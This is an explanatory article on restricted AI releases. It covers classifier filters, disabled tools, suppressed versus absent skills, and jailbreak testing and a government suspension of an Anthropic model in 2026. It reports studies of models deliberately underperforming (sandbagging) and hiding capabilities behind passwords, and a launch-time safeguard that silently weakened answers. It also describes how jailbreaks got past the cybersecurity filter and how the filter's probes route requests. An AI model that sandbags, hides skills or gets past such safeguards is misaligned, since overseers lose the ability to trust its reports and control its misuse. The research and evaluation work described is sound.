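# Restricted AI Releases: What Developers Hold Back and What Outsiders Can Recover

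## What does it mean to restrict a model that has already been trained?

A restricted AI release is a product that can do less than the model its developer trained. The developer may restrict the model by putting a filter in front of it, switching off its tools, capping how much anyone can use it, training it to be worse at a particular skill, or keeping it in-house and releasing a smaller model trained on its outputs.

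How much outsiders can restore depends mostly on whether the missing skill is suppressed or absent. A suppressed skill is still stored in the model but does not show in ordinary use. An absent skill is not stored in the model, because the model never learned it or the developer actually removed it. The two can look identical to a user, since both produce a poor answer. Researchers call it elicitation when they get a model to show a skill it already has, and teaching when they give it one it lacked. A recovery occurs when an outsider restores a skill that a restriction had withheld.

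### How a model gets its skills

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that set the strength of each connection. A program sets them during training by comparing the model's output with the desired output and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. The weights encode everything the model can do without outside help, but nobody can yet read a list of its skills from them.

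Pretraining comes first and costs the most. The developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound through the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model with broad but unrefined abilities. Further training, called post-training, turns it into something people can use.

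Much of this training uses two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model worked examples and adjusts the weights so that it produces similar answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples or rewards. Outsiders with the necessary access can also fine-tune a model.

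Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, made this much cheaper. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original weights and trained a small add-on beside them. Take a table of weights W₀ with d rows and k columns. They replaced it with

W₀ + BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r (the "rank") is far smaller than d or k. Only A and B change in training, and B starts at zero, so at first the add-on does nothing. Full fine-tuning would adjust d × k numbers; LoRA adjusts r × (d + k). For a square table 12,288 wide, a size found in OpenAI's GPT-3, that is about 151 million numbers against about 98,000 at rank 4. By adapting only some of GPT-3's tables, Hu and colleagues cut the file they had to save for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, though running the result still takes the full original model.

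Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that a small add-on matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized post-training datasets and fell behind only when the data exceeded its capacity. In reinforcement learning, it matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. The company's explanation is that each scored attempt provides about one bit of information. A run of 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each therefore provides about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 add-on for a model of 8 billion parameters has 3 million adjustable numbers. So a very small change to the weights may be enough to bring out a skill the model already has.

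The trained model is only one part of the product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines GPT-5 and other models with a chat window, web access and content checks. Developers also build scaffolds, software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns so it can work through a long task. Many restrictions work through this surrounding software and leave the model's weights unchanged.

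### What outsiders can reach

Most people use a model through a chat window, where the developer picks the tools, background instructions and filters, and the user types messages. A programming interface (API) lets outsiders send requests from their own software, so they can write detailed instructions and build a scaffold around the model, but the requests still run on the developer's machines and usually pass through its filters. With a fine-tuning service, outsiders upload examples and the developer trains a private copy of the model on them, but keeps the copy's weights. Open-weight models give the deepest access, because anyone can download and alter the weights.

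OpenAI, one of the largest providers, is narrowing access to fine-tuning. It closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026, and active customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Their existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can never take them back once they are downloadable, and that it loses sight of what people do with the copies. A filter that runs beside the model on the developer's servers does not affect anyone who runs the model elsewhere, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such outside safeguards as trivial to disable. However, running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes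 substantial computing power and expertise. The best open-weight models also trail the best closed ones by some months, so the models that outsiders can examine most fully are seldom the strongest.

Safety evaluators sometimes get access that ordinary customers don't. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort evaluators' access into black-box (sending requests and reading answers), grey-box (also seeing some of the model's internal numbers, or fine-tuning it on custom data) and white-box (seeing all the internals and fully controlling fine-tuning). Even black-box access can include a version of the model without refusal training or filters, which ordinary customers never see. Evaluators' time can also be limited. Those testing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, while the European Union's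 code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

### The kinds of restriction

The table sorts restrictions by what happens to the skill. "Weights" here means the weights of the model behind the product, whether or not anyone can download them.

| Restriction | What the developer does | Is the skill still in the weights? | Access an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|---|
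| Filter around the model | Runs a separate system that blocks flagged requests or answers, or sends them to a weaker model | Yes, unchanged | A version served without the filter, or downloadable weights |
| Disabled tools and usage limits | Withholds web access, code execution or memory; caps requests or running time | Yes, but the tools were never in the weights | A programming interface and a scaffold for missing tools; a larger allowance for caps |
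| Training that suppresses a skill | Trains the model to refuse, to perform worse, or to "unlearn" | Often, in whole or part | Sometimes chat; more reliably fine-tuning, through a service or on downloaded weights |
| Data or training left out | Filters a subject from the training data, or skips the training that would build the skill | No, or only fragments | None restores it; the outsider must teach it, which takes fine-tuning access and suitable data |
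| Smaller distilled release | Trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs and releases only the smaller | Only as much as the smaller model picked up | The larger model for the rest; fine-tuning access for whatever the smaller one holds but does not show |

The third row is the hardest to fill in. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, it said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cybersecurity skills. The result could range from a skill that was suppressed to one that never formed. Opus 4.7 was also less capable overall than Claude Mythos Preview, the stronger model Anthropic was holding back, so its weaker hacking ability cannot simply be attributed to that training. Published weights let outsiders test such questions directly, as they did with Chameleon, which Meta released without its ability to generate images.

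Leaving hazardous material out of the training data can be harder to undo than adding safeguards afterward. The *Singapore Consensus* describes an experiment in which filtering text about biological hazards out of the pretraining data made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject through fine-tuning as post-training safeguards did. Someone with enough data and computing power could still teach the model the missing material. Filtering can also remove useful knowledge, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

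Distillation, the method in the last row, trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". Researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. But the student learns only from the teacher's outputs on the chosen prompts, and a smaller network may be unable to learn everything the larger one can do. The student may therefore lack a skill that the teacher still has, and working on the student can't recover the teacher's version of it.

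### Why developers restrict

Safety is the reason developers give most prominently for restricting their strongest models. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026, it withheld Mythos Preview from the public over safety concerns, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026).

A developer can restrict a model because of cost rather than danger. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it included the model in subscription plans only through June 22. After that, subscribers were to pay for use of the same model, with the same weights, until the company had enough computing capacity.

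Competition is harder to isolate as a motive because companies rarely give it as their reason. The nearest case is a filter from the same launch that detects attempts to distill Fable 5 and sends those requests to a weaker model. Anthropic said it worried that rivals in authoritarian countries would copy the model's abilities and release them without safeguards. That is a safety argument, but the filter also protects the company's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. Charnock and colleagues find similarly mixed motives in evaluator access, where developers fear both misuse and leaking designs to competitors.

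Existing or expected laws can lead a developer to release different models in different regions. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which take images as well as text, from the European Union, citing the unpredictability of regulation there. It still released the text-only models in the EU.

### Exhibiting, possessing and hiding a capability

The everyday meaning of "having a skill", used so far, is too loose for deciding whether a restriction removed anything. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) offer definitions that they call informal. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits the capability under at least one "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability.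 A capability the model possesses is *hidden* from a party, such as the developer or an auditor, that does not know such a prompt.

Their example is translating single words from French to English. Suppose a model translates badly when simply asked to, but well when told to imitate a professional translator. That prompt contains no French, so the model already had the skill. If the tester instead pastes a French–English dictionary into the prompt, good translations prove only that the model can look words up.

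A skill can be hidden in this sense without anyone intending to hide it. Greenblatt and colleagues cite earlier work in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, which presumably nobody designed. They also built models that perform well only when given a password, so that they could be certain the hidden skills existed. Whether a skill is hidden also depends on the person, since an auditor may be unaware of a skill that the developer knows well.

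The definition counts only skills that prompts can bring out, a gap the paper acknowledges. If no prompt brings out a skill but a little fine-tuning would restore it, the model does not count as possessing that skill, even though anyone with the weights could exploit it. The broader term "suppressed skill" includes this case, since the skill is in the weights whether or not a prompt can bring it out.

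The definition also shows why a failed search never proves that a model lacks a skill. A tester needs only one working prompt to show that the model has the skill, but would have to rule out every reasonable prompt to show that it doesn't. Models read text in word-pieces called tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts that are only 20 tokens long. Most are gibberish, but nobody has a list of the reasonable ones. The search is even weaker on a public product, because a filter may block the model's answer before the tester sees it, and a cap on requests may leave too few results for reliable statistics.

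Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that prompting misses. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions (sandbagging), and a second team tried to identify them. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently brought out the hidden performance, while prompting did not do so reliably. But the same training sometimes also improved the models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

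A flat score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model lacks the skill either. Reinforcement learning can only reward good attempts that the model happens to make, so it can't strengthen a skill that never surfaces during training. Supervised fine-tuning may need more or better demonstrations than the tester has. Neither method shows what the model could do inside a good scaffold. A careful search that finds nothing does lower the odds that the skill is there, and how much depends on how hard the tester looked. Knowing what was in the training data would often help more than another round of tests, but outside evaluators seldom get that information in any detail.

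## What happens when the limit is a filter around the model?

A filter leaves the skill in the model's weights, so outsiders know it is still there. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public behind new filters, which Anthropic calls safety classifiers. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights, with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its program for organizations that defend important software and infrastructure.

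The filter withholds a lot of cybersecurity skill. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two products, the unfiltered model turned known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%). Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model that answers in Fable 5's place when a classifier fires, succeeded in 8.8% of attempts. On ExploitBench, a similar test that uses flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the filter flagged 407 of 410 runs. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 is about as good as Opus 4.8 at such work and reported no separate cybersecurity scores for Fable 5.

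### The path of a request

The cybersecurity filter has two stages. A probe, a detector that reads the numbers passing through Fable 5's layers, screens all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a second language model trained to recognize misuse. The system uses both results to decide whether to block the exchange. The filter can flag an exchange well into a task, and in the ExploitBench runs it did so after 27 turns on average.

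In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 then answers the flagged request, and the user sees a notice naming the model that replied. Software connected through the API gets only a refusal and a reason, unless its developer has turned on fallback.

Anthropic kept this scheme for later models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the classifiers on Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also check files, search results and saved memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a fallback. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. To disrupt coordinated attacks on the filters, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any answer appears.

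Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation, and work on building frontier AI models, such as designing the chips that train them. The AI-development safeguard worked differently at launch. According to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic weakened the model's performance on such work without telling the user, and expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Within days the company replaced this with a visible fallback.

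The biology and chemistry filter sends most requests on those subjects to Opus 4.8. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups because attackers and defenders often need the same help.

| Kind of request | Examples | What Fable 5's filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other public models can't find | Block, until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
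| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools already find | Allow many, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, responding to an attack | Allow, with some blocked by mistake |

Anthropic deliberately blocks part of the low-risk group as what it calls a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so the filter stops many that are probably harmless. The margin gives some protection against the classifiers' mistakes, since someone who finds a small gap in the filter will often get only those harmless requests through. It also let Anthropic release the model without waiting for a more precise filter. Fable 5's margin was wider than any earlier Claude model's.

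In Anthropic's early data, the classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions. That figure includes people who never ask about biology or security. When the testing company Vals AI asked Fable 5 questions from those two fields, it got refusals nearly 100% of the time, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

### How the filter held up in testing

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful tasks, while a narrow one works for one or a few tasks. Anthropic said at launch that it probably could not rule out universal jailbreaks. It aimed to make them so slow and expensive that it could catch an attacker first, and it began keeping all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days to help it do so.

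Anthropic built an automated attacker and allowed it 400 turns per task. The attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 behind their standard filters. In a public contest, people made about 100,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 fitted with nearly the same filter as Fable 5, and found two narrow jailbreaks but no universal one. However, the contestants had no API access, so they couldn't run the highly automated attacks that a determined group might.

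The UK AI Security Institute got further. Within a few hours its testers obtained answers to single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a longer attack, though they couldn't reliably make it finish one. In April the institute had found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS. The institute warned against concluding from its Fable 5 timings that Fable 5's filter is stronger, because it was still adapting its methods to long tasks and had little time before the launch.

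### The suspension of June 2026

Fable 5 stayed online for three days. On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, gave US officials a report that its researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to do so in a 1 p.m. call, citing a national security threat without explaining it.

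Anthropic received the formal order at 5:21 p.m. It was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs an export license. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented. The order barred every foreign national from both models, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

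Mythos 5 came back first. On June 26 the Commerce Department allowed access for named organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. The department withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters reported that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to inform it of malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the license requirement.

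According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit could reproduce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's small, cheap models.

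On this evidence, the researchers obtained answers that the filter should have blocked, but they did not recover the skill that sets Mythos 5 apart. However, Anthropic compared the models on the vulnerabilities in the report, which were too easy to show how Fable 5 would have done on harder ones once past the filter. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in the result. It said that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, had examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. That general endorsement of the filter doesn't settle what the Amazon method could reach.

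The government has given much less detail. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which drew on a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg News. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none surpassed the level set by Mythos. That argument is about what the model could do if the filter failed, whereas Anthropic's comparison is about what the model produced when the filter did fail. A source familiar with the government's thinking also complained that Anthropic had dismissed the report when it should have fixed the problem or paused access. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require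 them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

Security specialists outside both camps mostly questioned the order. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government had overreacted to it, since the researchers had asked for the kind of help defenders ordinarily need. The software developer Willison (2026) quoted the argument that nobody can remove this ability without making a model worse at fixing bugs. CNAS, writing while Fable 5 was still offline, treated the severity as unresolved.

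Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. In late July the company loosened the rule for a different model, Opus 5, which it had not deliberately trained on cybersecurity tasks. All users can use Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but its filter still blocks the same search in compiled programs, where attackers more often need it.

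### Judging how serious a bypass is

The two sides had no agreed way to measure what the Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with its Glasswing partners, among them Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It rates a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that were already available.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
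- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level should be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the result if the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, however broad or easy it is.

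Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found it in December 2021, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. A model that finds it today gives attackers nothing new, because every security scanner already detects it. By this standard, the Amazon findings would rate at or near zero if Anthropic's account of them is complete.

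Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is a reasonable way to judge whether it has helped attackers, but it makes each company's rating depend on its rivals' releases. If another developer released an equally skilled model with a looser filter, a jailbreak of Fable 5 would be rated less severe even though attackers had become more capable overall. The rating also depends on which models the reviewers use for comparison and how hard they try to elicit the skill from them. If they don't try hard enough, they will overestimate the jailbreak's severity.

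CNAS proposed a different set of four criteria: universality, depth, the danger of the output, and how many people could obtain or reproduce the method. Depth means whether the jailbreak works for one reply, a longer conversation or a long autonomous task. Anthropic's scale has no separate criterion for depth, although that is where the UK institute's results diverged. CNAS also proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each jailbreak and test it on models from across the industry. Such testing would have helped in June, when the only detailed comparison came from the company whose product was offline.

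### Access without the filter

Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, Anthropic can give a user the withheld skill by switching off a classifier. It can do this one subject at a time. At launch it planned a program for biology researchers that would turn off the biology and chemistry filters but keep the cybersecurity filter on.

Such programs address a problem that a better classifier can't fully solve. A security consultant with a client's permission and a criminal without it may send identical requests, so telling them apart requires information about who is asking. By autumn 2026 Anthropic was taking applications to a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program. It offers approved security teams Opus 5 with fewer restrictions but has kept the more capable Opus 5.5 out of the cyber program.

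OpenAI uses a similar two-level arrangement. It gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Sobhan (2026) also reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington had asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

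### What filters do to benchmark scores

Independent evaluators could not test Mythos 5, so they tested Fable 5 with the filter on. They had to decide how to handle cases where Fable 5 refused or Opus 4.8 answered instead, and their choices changed the results substantially.

Vals AI published scores for Fable 5 under two rules for handling refusals. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a wrong answer, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. The same change lowered its score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because few questions in that index were about filtered subjects.

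Neither rule measures the underlying model, because fallback answers mix in another model's ability and counting refusals as failures treats a blocked skill as an absent one. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, also reports a separate score for the tasks that Fable 5 completed without any help from Opus 4.8. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of those, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8% and well above Opus 4.8's 15.8%. This method excludes the other model's help, but it also removes many of the science tasks, so the score no longer covers the original exam.

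The ARC Prize Foundation did not run its verified tests of abstract reasoning because it didn't want Anthropic to hold its private questions for 30 days. The questions would lose their value if they leaked.

Anthropic can run the same model with and without the filter. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical work at a computer's command line, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials the filter fired and Opus 4.8, which scored 82.7% by itself, took over for the rest of the task. If the flagged tasks had been of average difficulty and the handover had cost nothing, the mixture would have scored

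0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 ≈ 86.9%.

The real score was 2.6 points lower. The flagged tasks may have been harder than average, or Opus 4.8 may have struggled to continue half-finished work, though some of the difference could be chance. So even knowing how often a filter fires is not enough to correct a score for the filter's effect.

The effect was larger on FrontierBench v0.1, a set of 74 harder tasks from the same team. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, classifiers flagged 42% of Fable 5's API calls, spread over 26% of its trials. For Opus 5 they flagged 5% of calls in 4% of trials, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol triggered none. Part of the difference is probably because the test includes computational biology, and Fable 5 falls back on biology questions while Opus 5 does not.

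Anthropic judged Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5, though Opus 5 scored 44.4% on FrontierBench, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 37.5% and Fable 5 at 33.7%. The filter may explain why Fable 5 scored lower than Opus 5. If Fable 5's flagged trials scored 18.7%, which was Opus 4.8's average on the whole test, then its other trials averaged about 39%. If the flagged trials all failed, the others averaged about 45.5%. Without its filter, Fable 5 could therefore be clearly worse than Opus 5 at these tasks or roughly as good, and only testing the unfiltered model could show which.

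## Can prompts and outside software make up for disabled tools?

Outsiders can often replace a disabled tool because the tool is software that runs outside the model. A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. When a chat product appears to run a program, the model writes the program and separate software runs it. If the developer switches that software off, anyone who can send requests to the model can write a substitute.

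The substitute for disabled tools is a scaffold, which many papers call a harness. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a harness as three procedures that surround a model and repeat until the task ends.

- C(s) selects the instructions, tool descriptions and history that the model sees before it responds.
- U carries out any action in the model's response and updates s.
- T(s) determines whether to stop.

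The weights affect only the response. A developer who disables a tool changes C and U, and an outsider with a programming interface can supply their own. The connection to each tool can be simple. In Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, a tool is anything that receives a name and an input and returns text, so the same scaffold can connect a model to a server, a phone or a Pokémon emulator.

### What the model loses

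| What the developer withholds | What the model can't do without it | What an outsider can add |
|---|---|---|
| Web access | Look up anything missing from its training data | A search program that puts its results into the next request |
| Code execution | Run or test the programs it writes | An isolated computer that runs the code and returns the output |
| Memory | Use anything from an earlier session | Files in which the model keeps notes, reloaded each time |
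| Long runs | Keep working through a task that takes hours | A loop that keeps sending requests and carries the work forward |

Memory matters in long runs because a model's instructions and earlier steps must all fit in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes the company's explanation that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before".

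An Anthropic engineer describes two remedies. Compaction replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary. A reset starts a fresh session with a file that describes the work so far and the next steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed resets because it tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it treated as its limit, and compaction alone didn't prevent this.

Summaries can also lose details that matter later. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added automatic compression of the history to a simple coding scaffold and had two models write whole programs. Compression cut the text the models processed by 54% and 77%, but their scores fell by 4.9 and 3.9 points.

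The benefit of notes depends on how well the model uses them. When Anthropic let its models keep notes in files while playing the card game Slay the Spire, the notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's.

Usage limits are harder to get around, because no outside program can add to the allowance. An outsider can save the work and resume when the allowance renews, pay for more, or use a scaffold that wastes less. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared scaffolds on questions that require browsing the web and reading files. On the harder questions, a simple loop averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, while a scaffold that wrote a plan first averaged 6.4. The two had somewhat different tools, which may account for part of the gap.

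### One task in three setups

Suppose a shop owner has a file of 40,000 sales and wants to know which month had the highest median sale. If the product can run code, the owner uploads the file and asks. The model writes a program that groups the sales by month and finds the middle value in each group. The product runs the program and adds the twelve results to the conversation. The model then names the month with the highest value.

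With code execution switched off, the model can still write a program to analyze a data file, but it can't run it. The file may be too long to paste into the conversation. If it does fit, the model has to sort thousands of numbers in text, where one mistake can change the answer. Someone who saw only a wrong answer might conclude that the model can't analyze data.

An outsider can rebuild the tool with a small scaffold:

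1. The scaffold sends the model the question, the file's name and column headings, and an instruction to put any Python code between two markers.
2. It looks for the markers in the reply and runs the code on the outsider's own computer.
3. It adds the output, or the error message, to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.
4. It repeats this until the model replies without code, and that reply is the answer.

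The owner could do the same by hand in a chat window, copying the program out and pasting the twelve numbers back in. The model could write the program in all three setups.

### When the model builds the missing tool

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, published in July 2026, describes a case in which the model replaced a missing tool without outside help. In a FrontierBench task, Opus 5 had to write code that would rebuild a machine part from a drawing as a 3D model in the design program FreeCAD. The setup deliberately gave the model no way to view the drawing. Opus 5 wrote its own computer-vision program to extract the part's geometry from the raw pixels, then reconstructed the whole part. It succeeded repeatedly, while no competing model with the same setup solved the task in five attempts.

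The setup removed one way of accessing the drawing, but Opus 5 could still write and run a program that read the image file. It already had the necessary skills in geometry, image processing and programming. To keep it from rebuilding the part, the testers would also have had to remove the file or the ability to run code.

The competing models failed with the same tools, so disabling a tool may stop one model but not a more capable one. However, Anthropic chose this example for a product launch and gave no success rate. The example is good evidence that Opus 5 can work around this missing tool, but it doesn't show how often models in general can do so.

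### How much prompts and scaffolds add

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put different improvements on one scale. They estimated how much more computing power a developer would have had to spend on training to get the same benefit, and called the result the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

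1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with an amount of computing power C.
2. Add the improvement, such as a tool or a better prompt, and measure the new performance p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that would produce p* without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, math and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so on these tests, learning to use tools helped more than a 20-fold increase in training compute.

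Toolformer needed fine-tuning, but someone who can only send requests could use several of the other methods. Showing a model a few solved examples produced a gain of more than 26 on one set of language tests. Asking it to reason step by step produced a gain of more than 9 on many tests. An agent scaffold called LATS produced a gain of more than 10 on a programming test, but it cost about 80 times as much to run as a plain prompt, so a usage cap could rule it out.

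Davidson and colleagues took their data from other papers and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. Scoring as well on a math test as a model trained with 20 times the compute doesn't make a model as good overall. Developers have since trained models to reason step by step by default, so prompting them to do it probably adds less now.

The evaluation group METR (2024) separated the effect of the developer's training from that of an outside scaffold. It assembled 195 tasks, including coding puzzles, server repairs and research questions, and allowed each agent 500,000 tokens per task. Its basic scaffold, much like the one in the shop example, offered only Python and a command line. With that scaffold, the raw pretrained GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of tasks, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%.

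METR then kept the June version and improved the scaffold. It switched to OpenAI's format for calling tools and added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. In the most elaborate scaffold, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked one. Success rose to 38%, an increase too small to rule out chance.

METR had spent only a day or two adapting its prompts to the raw model, so the 5% may be too low. With the same model, two popular scaffolds of the time, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic one. A failed attempt to replace a tool may therefore be due to the scaffold.

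### One model in different scaffolds

Newer comparisons disagree about how much the scaffold matters, even for the same model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites leaderboard results for SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. The six leading models were 4.9 points apart in the standard scaffold, so changing the scaffold made more difference than changing the model.

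On an older set of repair tasks, SWE-bench Verified, the same model scored 76.8% in a scaffold of about 100 lines and 77.6% in a much richer one, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no clear benefit from Claude Code either. METR compared it with a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The score was the length of task the model could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. When METR resampled its results, Claude Code came out ahead 50.7% of the time. Quadrupling the token budget barely changed its score. Claude Code may have lost some of its advantage because METR's agents worked alone, while most people who use it check in on the work.

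Starace held more conditions constant, running five models in three scaffolds with three attempts per question. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the simple loop and 84% in a scaffold that used it as planner, actor and rater in turn. GPT-5.5's best and worst scaffolds were only 6 points apart. The 28-point gap excludes attempts that hit a software error in Anthropic's service, and counting those as failures reduces it to 14 points. The simple loop also had a different web tool and no text editor, so part of the gap may come from the tools rather than from dividing the work into roles.

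Adding tools doesn't always help. Zhang and colleagues cite a test by the software company Vercel in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. In Hu and colleagues' tests on writing whole programs, special tools for reading and editing files raised one model's score by 4.6 points. Adding helper agents designed for the task raised the score by 5.9 points, but general-purpose helpers lowered it.

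The best scaffold also depends on the model. *PolyWorkBench* (2026) tested eight models in up to four scaffolds and found that the choice of scaffold could change a model's pass rate by as much as 22.5 points or hardly at all. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which covers 66 model-scaffold combinations, offers one reason. GPT did well in a sparse scaffold because it set time limits on most of its own commands, while Kimi made more errors and benefited from a scaffold that caught them. Spending more did not reliably raise the score.

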